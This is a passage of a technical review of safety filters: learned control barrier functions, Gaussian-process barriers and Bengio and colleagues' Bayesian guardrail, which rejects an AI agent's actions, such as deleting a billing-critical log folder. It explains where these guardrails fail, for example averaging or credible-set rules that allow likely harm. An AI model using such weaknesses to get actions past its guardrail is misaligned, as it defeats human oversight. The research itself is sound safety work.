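The filter needs f and g every time it solves the program, so an error in the model of the brakes leads directly to a wrong limit. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, avoid this with a function that takes both the state and the proposed action. The filter permits the action if the function's value is zero or less, and doesn't have to predict the next state. They can train this function on recorded transitions with the help of a safe expert controller. The training data still come from one system, so a car with new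 brakes would need a newly trained function.

### Training the barrier from demonstrations

B was easy to write down for a car and a wall. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a neural network to serve as B when nobody has specified the failure set. Their algorithm needs the dynamics, a set of safe demonstrations and a *reference controller*, which performs the task without regard to safety, for example by heading straight for the goal. The reference controller replaces the reward in the two-player game. In this version, the counterpart of a policy that earns more than the expert is the reference controller running behind a filter that is still too permissive.

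1. Set the constraint function and the barrier to zero everywhere, so that every state initially counts as safe.
2. Run the reference controller without a filter from random starting points. Label each state it visits as unsafe if the constraint function gives it a score of at least δ, and as safe otherwise.
3. Train the barrier on these labels.
4. Run the reference controller again, this time behind a filter that uses the new barrier in the quadratic program.
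5. Retrain the constraint function to tell the states in these filtered runs from the states in the demonstrations, and go back to step 2.

In the last round, the algorithm stops after step 3 and returns the barrier.

The loss for the constraint function is the sum of squared errors between its score and a target, which is 1 for states from the filtered runs and −1 for states from the demonstrations. If the filter lets the system reach states the expert never visited, their score rises and the next barrier excludes them.

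The loss for the barrier is the sum of three penalties. The first applies when the barrier isn't clearly positive on a state labelled safe, and the second when it isn't clearly negative on a state labelled unsafe. The third applies when an action that led from one safe state to another fails the barrier condition or only just meets it. Without the third penalty, the network would be trained only to classify states, and training wouldn't favour a barrier that leaves the system a way of staying safe.

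Training a barrier in every round is slow, so in their main experiments Yang and Sibai trained one only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid of possible controls and, among those that didn't lead to a forbidden state at the next step, picked the one closest to the reference controller's choice.

### Results on four systems

All four tests were simulations. In the *single integrator* test, a point robot sets its velocity directly and must pass a circular obstacle. An inverted pendulum must stay within limits on its angle and speed. A *Dubins car*, which drives at constant speed and can only steer, must avoid a square obstacle. The hardest system, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, has six state variables and must avoid the ground.

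One baseline, ROCBF, comes from *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021). It learns a barrier that allows for bounded errors in the dynamics and the measurements. As Yang and Sibai describe it, ROCBF finds the outer edge of the demonstrated states and labels the states there as unsafe. Another comparison uses a barrier trained on the reference controller's states with the true safety labels, which shows how much performance is lost by inferring the labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

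| System | ROCBF | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

With ROCBF, the point robot never collided but rarely reached its goal, because the barrier treated some areas the expert had driven through as unsafe. Judging a filter therefore requires its success rate as well as its collision rate.

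The inferred labels worked almost as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car. On the quadrotor, they led to collisions in 17.1 per cent of runs, compared with 1.5 per cent for the true labels. Some of this gap seems to come from the shortcut in training, since the full algorithm had 9.3 per cent collisions and 87.6 per cent success. The barrier was also useful. When Yang and Sibai skipped it and checked a grid of controls against the learned constraint, the quadrotor collided in 24.2 per cent of runs, even with a grid so fine that the filter took about seven times as long to run.

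The tests also favoured the method. The experts were themselves barrier filters, wrapped around the same reference controllers that the algorithm received, so they departed from those controllers only for safety. Human drivers also depart from the shortest route out of habit or to enjoy the view. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the algorithm would treat such departures as evidence of danger and learn an overly conservative constraint.

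*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can locate an obstacle it can't see by watching a teammate's barrier filter change a single action. The direction of the change gives the direction of the obstacle. The distance follows from the barrier condition, which holds with equality whenever the filter intervenes. If the obstacle is round and its size is known, only one position is possible. The teammate must have enough control over its own movement. The observer must also know the action the teammate originally intended and the formula its filter uses, neither of which a human demonstration provides.

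### How the threshold discards uncertainty

The constraint function gives each state a score between −1 and 1, which looks like a degree of confidence that the state is unsafe. The squared loss gives it a different meaning. If the network could fit every state separately, the best score for a state would be

score = (visits in filtered runs − visits in demonstrations) ÷ (total visits)

With δ at 0.6, a state counts as unsafe when the filtered runs visit it at least four times as often as the expert does. Four visits against one give the same score as 4,000 against 1,000, although the first is very weak evidence. A state that the filtered runs visited once and the expert never visited gets the highest possible score. The score therefore measures how much two sets of runs disagree, and it contains no information about how much data lies behind the disagreement. (A real network smooths the scores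 across neighbouring states, which helps a little but doesn't bring the counts back.)

The threshold then also removes the differences between scores. In the barrier's training data, states that scored 0.61 and 1 are both labeled unsafe, while a state that scored 0.59 is labeled safe. The quadratic program therefore cannot make the filter more careful where the evidence was weak. A barrier with a posterior over the safe set would keep that information.

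Yang and Sibai also report that a poor choice of δ can make the filter much worse. They set it to 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.4 for the Dubins car and 0.6 for the other two systems, and they recommend trying a range of values on validation data. That works in a simulator with a known obstacle, but counting collisions requires the true failure set, which the method is supposed to do without. Held-out safe demonstrations could reveal false blocks at a given threshold but not missed violations, because they contain no violations.

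The learned constraint marks places the expert never visited as unsafe. In the single-integrator test, the demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, so the constraint marked the open ground further away as unsafe too. This is a defensible default, because missing data leads the filter to block safe actions rather than allow unsafe ones. But the filter then treats that open ground the same way as the obstacle, and a designer can't tell from the labels where more demonstrations would help.

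Yes-or-no labels can also make a filter react late. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows, for camera-based filters, that a constraint defined by a classifier gives the barrier a poor signal, so the filter can't distinguish safer actions from less safe ones until the last moment. In the braking example, B falls steadily from 60 to zero as the car approaches the wall, giving the filter a slope to respond to. If B were 1 everywhere on the safe side and −1 beyond it, there would be no such slope. The labels don't give the barrier any shape inside the safe set, though Yang and Sibai's third penalty should add some.

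### Other sources of unsafe examples

Demonstrations contain no unsafe states, so every method of this kind has to get examples of them elsewhere. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) draw a small ball around every demonstrated state and use the states in a thin layer around the combined region as unsafe examples, whether or not they are actually unsafe.

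In return they get a proof. For example, if the barrier is at most −0.3 at every sample in the layer and can't change by more than 5 per unit of distance, it must be negative everywhere within 0.06 of a sample. Samples spaced closely enough therefore guarantee that it is negative throughout the layer. The same reasoning extends the barrier condition from the demonstrated states to the states between them. If all the checks succeed and the dynamics model is correct, the barrier is valid and the filter can keep the system inside the demonstrated region, a guarantee that Yang and Sibai's networks lack.

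The number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. Covering a region 60 times as wide as the spacing between samples takes 3,600 samples in two dimensions and about 47 billion in six. Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem in a two-dimensional example. They also trained two barriers for a pair of simulated aircraft with six state variables, one from an automatic controller's flights and the other from flights in which people steered both aircraft in a video game. Both barriers kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. However, the unsafe examples were states in which the aircraft were already too close or nearly too close, which meant the designers had to know the failure set in advance.

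Castañeda and colleagues get unsafe examples from the actions the expert doesn't take. They train a model of how likely the expert is to choose each action in a given state, sample actions at random, and simulate the unlikely ones for one time step. They label the resulting states unsafe. The method needs no reward or reference controller, and the demonstrations don't have to accomplish anything as long as they are safe.

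In two simulations with image input, the resulting filter cut the time a robot spent in collision or outside its room from 46.7 to 0.3 per cent, and the time a car spent in collision from 81 to 1.6 per cent. At its strictest setting, a simpler filter that just rejected unlikely actions cut these figures only to 2.5 and 8.8 per cent, and it changed the controls far more. A filter based on disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models hardly reduced collisions. Castañeda and colleagues note that their training enforces the barrier conditions only at individual data points, so they can't guarantee that the system stays near the demonstrations.

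Yang and Sibai got much worse results with this method, with collision rates of 65.7 per cent on the quadrotor and 2.8 per cent on the pendulum. They attribute this to areas where demonstrations are dense. An unusual action there often leads to a state that another demonstration visited, so the same state receives both labels. They expect this to matter less in systems with many dimensions, although the quadrotor's six variables were evidently too few for the method to work well.

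Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, label states more crudely. While a robot learns to imitate an expert, they label every state the expert visits as safe and every state the robot visits as unsafe, and the barrier is the classifier that separates the two. The method needs a record of the expert's states but not of the expert's actions. In a navigation task, they report fewer collisions than with standard imitation methods. They describe the labeling rule as a simplifying assumption, and it becomes less accurate as the robot gets better at imitating the expert, because more of the states labeled unsafe are in fact safe.

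A learned constraint can also be too permissive. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes a method that can recover a guaranteed underapproximation of the constraint, a region that lies entirely within what is forbidden. A filter built on such a region would never block a permitted state by mistake, but it would miss violations wherever the demonstrations don't prove that a state is forbidden.

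*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) treats places the expert never visited more selectively. It again uses the idea of forgone reward, but applies it to short detours. The algorithm learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the controls, and simulates the result. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the algorithm treats it as an example of a violation. It does not treat unvisited places as violations if they offer no such advantage.

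If the expert's behaviour is the best that the constraint allows, any better detour must break the constraint somewhere. In its ideal form, the test identifies the failure set rather than the unsafe set. A detour that hasn't yet failed but can no longer avoid failure has a future value of minus infinity, so the algorithm wouldn't select it. The practical version distinguishes the two sets less clearly, because it estimates future value from the expert's own runs and raises the constraint's average value along the whole detour, including the harmless part at the start.

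In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe runs. On five simulated robots, their method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent relative to ICSDICE. In these experiments, the learned constraint guided a planner or screened the training data for a policy, so nobody has measured how well it works as a runtime filter. The method also depends on a known reward, an expert who comes close to maximising it, and a dynamics model that remains accurate on detours not covered by its data.

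## A barrier filter that carries a posterior over the safe set

If the barrier is a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function, the limit on the control depends on the best estimate of the barrier and on how much data supports that estimate.

The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a posterior over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every point. Suppose a robot has measured its distance from the nearest obstacle in a few places. Near a measurement, the mean follows the data and the variance is small. Further away, the mean returns to a default value and the variance grows. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the designer has to supply this default (the prior mean), a model of the measurement noise and a *kernel*, which determines how closely the values at two points are related. The kernel's *length scale* sets how far away a measurement is still informative.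 The values at any group of points are jointly Gaussian, meaning every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve.

### Deriving the filter

Suppose that the dynamics are known and only the barrier B is uncertain. For a control u, the ordinary barrier condition requires ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) to be non-negative. With a smooth kernel, the slope ∇B is Gaussian too, and jointly Gaussian with the value of B at the same point. For any fixed u, f(x) + g(x)u is a known velocity. The whole expression is then a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers, so it is also Gaussian. If its mean is m(u) and its standard deviation is s(u), the condition holds with the chosen probability when

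m(u) − z·s(u) ≥ 0

For a probability of 95 per cent, z is 1.645.

The mean is linear in u. The variance is quadratic in u because the control multiplies the uncertain slope, so the standard deviation is the length of a vector that changes linearly with u. An inequality of this form is a *second-order cone constraint*. Finding the nearest permitted control is no longer a quadratic program, but it is still a convex problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

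For example, a robot drives straight at a wall and controls its speed u directly. It estimates the distance as 0.5 metres and the slope as −1, because B falls by one for every metre forward. With α at 1, the ordinary filter requires 0.5 − u ≥ 0 and allows speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. Now suppose the distance has a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope, which the robot also has to infer from noisy readings, has an independent standard deviation of 0.2. The condition becomes

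0.5 − u ≥ 1.645 × √(0.1² + 0.2²u²)

The two sides are equal at about 0.31 metres per second, which is the new limit. Subtracting a margin for the distance alone would give a limit of 0.34. The uncertain slope lowers it by a further 0.03, and its effect grows with speed.

A designer who knows hard limits on the errors doesn't need a posterior. Long, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, train a neural network to estimate distances from laser scans, and require the barrier condition to hold for the worst combination of errors in value and slope. The constraint is uncertain, but the dynamics are known. In the example, if each error is at most 1.645 standard deviations, this filter allows only 0.25 metres per second, because it assumes both errors are at their worst at once.

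### When no control satisfies the condition

An ordinary barrier condition with a non-zero slope always has a solution if the control can be large enough, because the robot can back away. With an uncertain barrier, there may be no solution at all. The table shows which speeds the filter allows in the example for different values of the two standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the distance | Standard deviation of the slope | Permitted speeds (m/s) |
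|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Up to 0.5 forwards |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Up to 0.31 forwards |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Only backwards, at 0.16 or more |
| 0.1 | 1 | From 0.76 backwards to 0.17 forwards |
| 0.5 | 1 | None |

In the last row, standing still fails because the required margin is 0.82 and the estimated distance is only 0.5. Backing away doesn't help either. The estimated slope is −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so there is a 16 per cent chance that backing away brings the robot closer to danger. Each extra metre per second backwards adds 1 to the mean but eventually about 1.6 to the required margin.

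Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, worked out exactly when a permitted control exists. There, the barrier is known and the dynamics are uncertain, so the Gaussian process predicts the model's error in the rate of change of B, but the resulting constraint has the same form. A permitted control is certain to exist if, in some direction, the control's expected effect on B grows faster than z times the uncertainty about that effect. In the example, this requires the slope's standard deviation to be below 0.61. The filter can check this quickly before it looks for a control. However, the test assumes there is no limit on the size of the control, which is not true of real brakes.

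Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated cruise control. The car aimed for 24 metres per second but had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car travelling at 14. The filter's model gave the car half its true mass and half its true rolling resistance. With an ordinary barrier filter using this model, the car got too close after about seven seconds. They fitted a Gaussian process to the data from that run and ran the simulation again with their own filter. They stopped a run whenever no permitted control remained, then added its data to the training set. After seven runs and 189 data points, the car kept its distance throughout, and the filter performed almost as well as one with the true model.

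In the runs that ended early, the filter ran out of permitted controls before the car became unsafe, which is the right order. A simulation can stop at that point, but a car on a road still needs a control input, so the filter needs a separate fallback action, which this method doesn't provide. The first batch of data also came from a violation.

### Tests with an uncertain constraint

Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2022), in *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions*, tested a simpler rule on a small quadrotor. The constraint is uncertain and the dynamics are known. They subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean and treat the result as an ordinary barrier. In the flights with an uncertain map, they used

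B(x) = μ(x) − 4σ²(x)

If the standard deviation in the wall example is 0.1 everywhere nearby, B is 0.46, and so is the speed limit. If the standard deviation is 0.4, B is negative, and the filter treats the robot as already outside the safe set. The rule still gives a quadratic program and discourages the robot from moving towards places with little data, where the variance is higher.

The factor of 4 doesn't correspond to any probability. The rule also subtracts a variance from a mean, so its result depends on the choice of units. With an estimate of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the filter computes 0.5 − 0.04 and treats the robot as safe, but in centimetres it computes 50 − 400 and treats the same robot as unsafe.

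In one test, the quadrotor's safe set started with only its starting position. A joystick supplied the proposed actions while the software collected noisy safety readings along the route. The safe set grew as the readings increased from 15 to 31 and eventually to more than 300, by which time the two obstacles lay outside it. The software calculated each reading from the obstacles' positions and added noise, so the test didn't include the errors of a real distance sensor.

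In another test, the quadrotor had to stay inside a circle with a radius of 0.35 metres while the filter received noisy position estimates. It left the circle at all three noise levels with an ordinary barrier, but at none of them with the Gaussian process. The comparison was uneven, because the Gaussian process filter was given the noise level and the ordinary barrier had no margin for noise. Having the ordinary barrier enforce a smaller circle might have worked just as well.

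When the constraint and the dynamics are both uncertain, the barrier condition includes the product of an uncertain slope and an uncertain velocity, which isn't Gaussian. *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (Long, Dhiman and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. The multiplier z becomes √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chosen probability. For 95 per cent, it rises from 1.645 to 4.36. With the same standard deviations as before, the speed limit in the wall example would fall from 0.31 to 0.06 metres per second.

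They tested this filter on a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner, running it ten times in each of ten environments. At the lowest noise level, the robot completed 82 per cent of runs with an ordinary barrier filter, 98 per cent with p at 0.2, and all of them with p at 0.4 or 0.8. When the noise doubled, the completion rate fell to 65 per cent with the ordinary filter and 92 per cent with p at 0.2. A p of 0.2 is safer than it sounds because Cantelli's inequality is conservative. The multiplier is still 0.5, and if the condition is close to Gaussian, it holds with a probability of about 69 per cent.

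The variances in this test came from neural networks rather than an exact Gaussian process. Long and colleagues ran each network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and used the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. These estimates seem to have been too low, which would make even a filter with the correct formula too permissive. At the highest noise level, the average distance error on the obstacles' surfaces was 0.046, while the network's estimate was 0.024.

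Distance to an obstacle works as a barrier here because the wheeled robot controls its speed directly and can stop at once. For the car that needs 40 metres to stop, a posterior over distance would describe the failure set but not the unsafe set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier barriers computed from sensor data at runtime have safe sets that don't approximate the largest safe set.

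### Safety at each instant and over a whole run

Limiting the risk at each step doesn't limit the risk over a whole run, as with the drone's repeated detours. Suppose the barrier condition holds with 95 per cent probability at each of 100 checks over ten seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of it holding at every check would be only about 0.6 per cent.

In practice, the errors are correlated, because there is only one true barrier. If the filter overestimates the distance to the wall at one point, it probably overestimates it ten centimetres further on too. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 95 per cent. The actual figure depends on the kernel and on how far the robot travels. Breaking the condition doesn't always lead to a violation either, because a robot well inside the safe set can briefly approach the boundary too quickly and still slow down in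 time.

A crude solution is to divide the permitted 5 per cent among the 100 checks. Each check must then hold with 99.95 per cent probability, which raises z to 3.29 and lowers the speed limit in the wall example to 0.16 metres per second. This works no matter how the errors are related, but the designer has to know the number of checks in advance, and longer runs need a larger margin.

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) avoids this waste by calculating the probability for a whole path. The constraint is uncertain and the dynamics are known. At each point of an expert's demonstration, the algorithm checks whether a small change would have improved the path without breaking any known limit. If so, the point must lie on the boundary of the unknown constraint, because the expert would otherwise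 have made the change. The direction of the missed improvement shows which way the boundary faces. The algorithm then fits a Gaussian process to these boundary points and directions.

For a path with K points, the Gaussian process gives a K-dimensional Gaussian distribution that includes the correlations between the errors at those points. The planner integrates this distribution to find the probability that all K points are safe, and rejects the path if that probability is too low. With a required probability of 90 per cent, all five plans for a simulated car and all six for a simulated quadrotor avoided the true forbidden areas. Planning averaged three minutes for the car and 90 seconds for the quadrotor, which is far too slow for a filter that has to check every action. The calculation also covers only the K points, not the path between them.

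Chou and colleagues also measured the downside of a larger margin when each state is judged separately. The table gives the percentage of states that the learned constraint wrongly marked as safe, then the percentage it wrongly marked as unsafe.

| Forbidden area | Mean only | Margin of 1 standard deviation | Margin of 2.33 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 1.3 | 0 / 4.7 |
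| Tree | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 11.1 | 0 / 37.8 |
| High ground on a map | 1.74 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 58.8 | 0.04 / 66.3 |
| Two boxes | 3.23 / 1.65 | 0.46 / 81.1 | 0.14 / 87.2 |

On the map, a margin of one standard deviation removed about four-fifths of the missed violations but wrongly marked 59 per cent of states as unsafe. Most of these states were far from the demonstrations, where the variance is high. Unlike yes-or-no labels, though, the variance shows the designer where more demonstrations would help.

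A wider margin can make the error bound hold for every state and control at once, and Castañeda and colleagues use a theorem that gives such a margin. If the bound holds with 95 per cent probability, a run is safe with at least that probability, provided the filter always finds a permitted control. But the theorem's multiplier on the standard deviation includes a measure of how much the data can reveal about the unknown function. If this measure is at least 1, the multiplier for 189 data points is more than 400. With the standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 in the wall example, such a filter would block every speed, including zero.

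*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires that, with at least a chosen probability, the state and the control stay within their limits at every future step. To achieve this, the method looks for a set of states that the system can stay in with that probability. The dynamics are uncertain, but the limits are known.

All of these probabilities depend on the kernel. Suppose a robot has measured its distance from the nearest obstacle every half metre and found plenty of room, and the kernel's length scale is two metres. The posterior variance at points between the measurements will be small, even if there is a thin pole between two of them. A probability calculated for the whole path would not account for the pole either, because it uses the same posterior.

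### Replacing the probability with a distance

Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026), in *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, treat the constraint as uncertain and the dynamics as known. Their barrier is the mean of a Gaussian process fitted to points a sensor has detected on the obstacles' surfaces, and they do not use the variance. They choose the length scale so that the barrier is negative everywhere within a required distance of an obstacle, including the parts of its surface between the detected points.

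In the simulation, the point at the front of the robot had to stay at least 0.45 metres from every obstacle. The barrier included a further 0.16 metres because obstacles can move while a scan is in use, 0.28 metres for gaps between the detected points, and 0.01 metres for an approximation that makes the barrier smooth. It therefore became negative about 0.9 metres from an isolated detected point, twice the required distance.

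In return, the guarantee is deterministic and covers the whole run. If the robot starts in the safe set and a permitted control always exists, it always keeps the required distance from obstacles. In the simulation, the robot kept this distance from static and moving obstacles while heading for a target 48 metres away, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 and 10. Zarabini and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that a permitted control always exists, so the problem from the cruise-control test remains.

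They also assume known limits on how fast the obstacles' boundaries move and on the gaps between detected points. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because a robot's own sensor can't see the far side of an obstacle or anything hidden behind it. In their simulation, the camera looked down from above and could see every obstacle completely.

The prior mean determines how the filter treats places without data. Khan and colleagues set it to zero and subtract the variance, so unexplored places count as unsafe and the filter may block safe actions there. Zarabini and colleagues use a positive prior mean, so any place far from a detected point counts as safe. If the camera missed an obstacle completely, this filter would let the robot drive into it.

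## A guardrail that rejects actions by a posterior over theories of harm

The Gaussian process filters had a posterior over a single function, and the kernel determined in advance what that function could look like. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, published at UAI 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a posterior over complete explanations of how the world works. Their filter, which they call a guardrail, rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible explanation gives it too high a probability of harm. The "oracle" in the title is a hypothetical system that can compute this posterior. They prove limits on the true probability of harm that hold even when the correct explanation is unknown.

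### Theories and the harm variable

Suppose a software agent is running out of disk space and proposes to delete a folder of old log files. There are three explanations of what the folder is for:

- Under the *unused* theory, nobody needs the files, and deleting them causes harm with probability 0.01.
- Under the *analyst* theory, someone looks at them now and then, and the probability is 0.08.
- Under the *billing* theory, the billing system reads them every few days, and the probability is 0.90.

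A *theory* τ is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. The variable H equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and each theory gives a probability h(τ) that H = 1 for any proposed action. The *prior* P(τ) is a theory's weight before any data arrive. The *posterior* P(τ | D) is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data D under the theory.

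Suppose the three theories start with equal priors of 1/3, and nobody opens the folder for a week. If such a week is 14 times as probable under the unused theory as under the billing theory, and 5 times as probable under the analyst theory as under the billing theory, the posteriors are 14/20 (0.70) for the unused theory, 5/20 (0.25) for the analyst theory and 1/20 (0.05) for the billing theory.

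In a Markov decision process, a theory can supply the probabilities of the next states, and a separate rule can give the probability that each state is harmful. The calculation then resembles a probabilistic shield's, except that nobody knows whether the model is correct. The designer doesn't have to write down a constraint, but does need a source of data that contains information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave how to build that source to future work.

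### Three rules for the same action

The obvious way to estimate the probability of harm is to average it over the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For the deletion, this gives 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.072. That is below the limit of 0.10, so the guardrail allows the deletion, even though the probability of harm is 0.90 if the billing theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm works like a vote, so if only the member who is right foresees the harm, the others outvote them. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but real theories aren't equally plausible, and this would let a single far-fetched theory block an action. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose two rules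 that use the posterior to limit which theories can do so.

The *most-cautious rule* multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and compares that theory's probability of harm with the limit. The products here are 0.007, 0.020 and 0.045, so the rule selects the billing theory and rejects the deletion.

The *credible-set rule* ranks the theories by posterior, then divides each theory's posterior by the combined posterior of that theory and every theory ranked above it. A theory belongs to the credible set if this ratio is at least α, a number between 0 and 1. The ratio is 1 for the unused theory, about 0.26 (0.25/0.95) for the analyst theory, and 0.05 for the billing theory. The guardrail rejects the action if any theory in the set gives a probability of harm above the limit.

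| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Decision at a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.072 | Allow |
| Most-cautious | 0.90 | Reject |
| Credible set, α = 0.10 | 0.08 | Allow |
| Credible set, α = 0.04 | 0.90 | Reject |

The average isn't always the most permissive of the three. Suppose one theory has posterior 0.50 and gives a harm probability of 0.09. Ten others each have posterior 0.05 and give a harm probability of 0.80, each because a different system might depend on the files. The average is 0.445, so the guardrail should reject the deletion. But the largest product of posterior and harm probability is 0.50 × 0.09 = 0.045, against 0.04 for each of the ten, so the most-cautious rule selects the theory with a harm probability of 0.09 and allows the deletion. The credible-set rule with α at 0.10 allows it too, because the highest ratio among the ten is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.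 Both rules apply to theories one at a time, so they can allow an action that is likely to cause harm according to many theories with low posteriors.

### The bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 justifies the most-cautious rule when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The set of theories must be finite or countable, the theories must all be different distributions, and the true theory τ* must be among them with a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some time onwards it is higher than that of any rival. The proposition says that from then on

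h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), where τ̃ is the theory with the largest P(τ | D) · h(τ)

In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one given by the most cautious theory that is still plausible. The proof takes one line:

P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*)

The left inequality holds because the true theory now has the highest posterior, and the right one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives the result.

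The proposition doesn't specify how much data this takes. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's by an amount called the relative entropy, which measures how differently the two theories predict the data. If the coin is fair and the rival theory gives heads 60 per cent of the time, the relative entropy is about 0.02 per toss. Starting from equal priors, it takes about 226 tosses to make the true theory 100 times as probable as the rival.

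The rule may work before the true theory has the highest posterior, but this isn't guaranteed. In the deletion example, the billing theory has a posterior of only 0.05, so if that theory is true, the guardrail rejected the deletion by luck. If the posterior were 0.02 for the billing theory and 0.73 for the unused theory, the analyst theory would have the largest product and the guardrail would allow the deletion.

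Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because its observations depend on its actions, which depend on its earlier observations and on which actions the guardrail rejects.

### The bound for dependent data

The credible-set rule comes with a guarantee that allows the data to depend on each other in any way and applies from the first observation. Proposition 4.4 says that if

α < δ · P(τ*)

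then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the credible set at every time. Proposition 4.5 follows directly. With the same probability, at every time and for every proposed action,

h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) among the theories in the credible set

The proof has to show that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to lose most of its value. Let W be 1 divided by that posterior, which rises when the evidence is misleading. Suppose there are two theories, each with a posterior of 0.5, so W is 2. The true theory gives a 50 per cent chance that somebody opens the folder tomorrow, and the rival gives 90 per cent. If somebody does, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. If nobody does, the posterior rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely under the true theory, so the average of W tomorrow is 2, the same as today.

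This works for any number of theories. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new W = W × (average probability of z over all theories) ÷ (probability of z under the true theory)

The expected next value of W is the sum, over every z, of the true probability of z times the value W would then take. The true probability cancels the denominator, which leaves the present W times a sum of averaged probabilities. That sum can't exceed 1, so the expected next value of W is never above its present value. A quantity with this property is called a *supermartingale*.

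A gambler's money at fair or unfavourable odds is another example. Someone who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average. Ville's inequality extends this bound to every supermartingale that can't become negative. In the deletion example, the prior is 1/3, so W starts at 3 and its chance of ever reaching 25 is at most 3/25, or 12 per cent. The probability that the true theory's posterior always stays above 1/25, or 0.04, is therefore at least 88 per cent.

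The combined posterior in the credible-set test can't exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α passes the test. The guarantee therefore holds with a probability of about 88 per cent when α is 0.04 and 70 per cent when α is 0.10. The remaining 30 per cent at α = 0.10 includes the case where the billing theory is true but outside the set.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the lower limit on the true theory's posterior can hardly be improved. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent and gives a particular first observation a 5 per cent chance, while its only rival gives it a 100 per cent chance. In the 5 per cent of cases where that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.05 per cent, which is almost exactly δ times the prior when δ is 5 per cent. If the two theories make the same predictions from then on, no later evidence can raise it.

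Proposition 4.3 gives another bound, which needs no credible set. It equals the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ · P(τ*). In the deletion example with δ = 0.12, the bound is 0.045/0.04, or about 1.1, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1.

The guarantee covers all checks together, so the chance that it fails doesn't grow with each check, as it could for the Gaussian process filters. But it limits only the error in the harm estimate. The true risks of the allowed actions still add up, as they did for the delivery drone.

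### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. They used a *bandit*, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten features, all either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones, the same for every arm, determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both lists had a 1, and individual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each possible hidden list was a theory, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all with equal priors.

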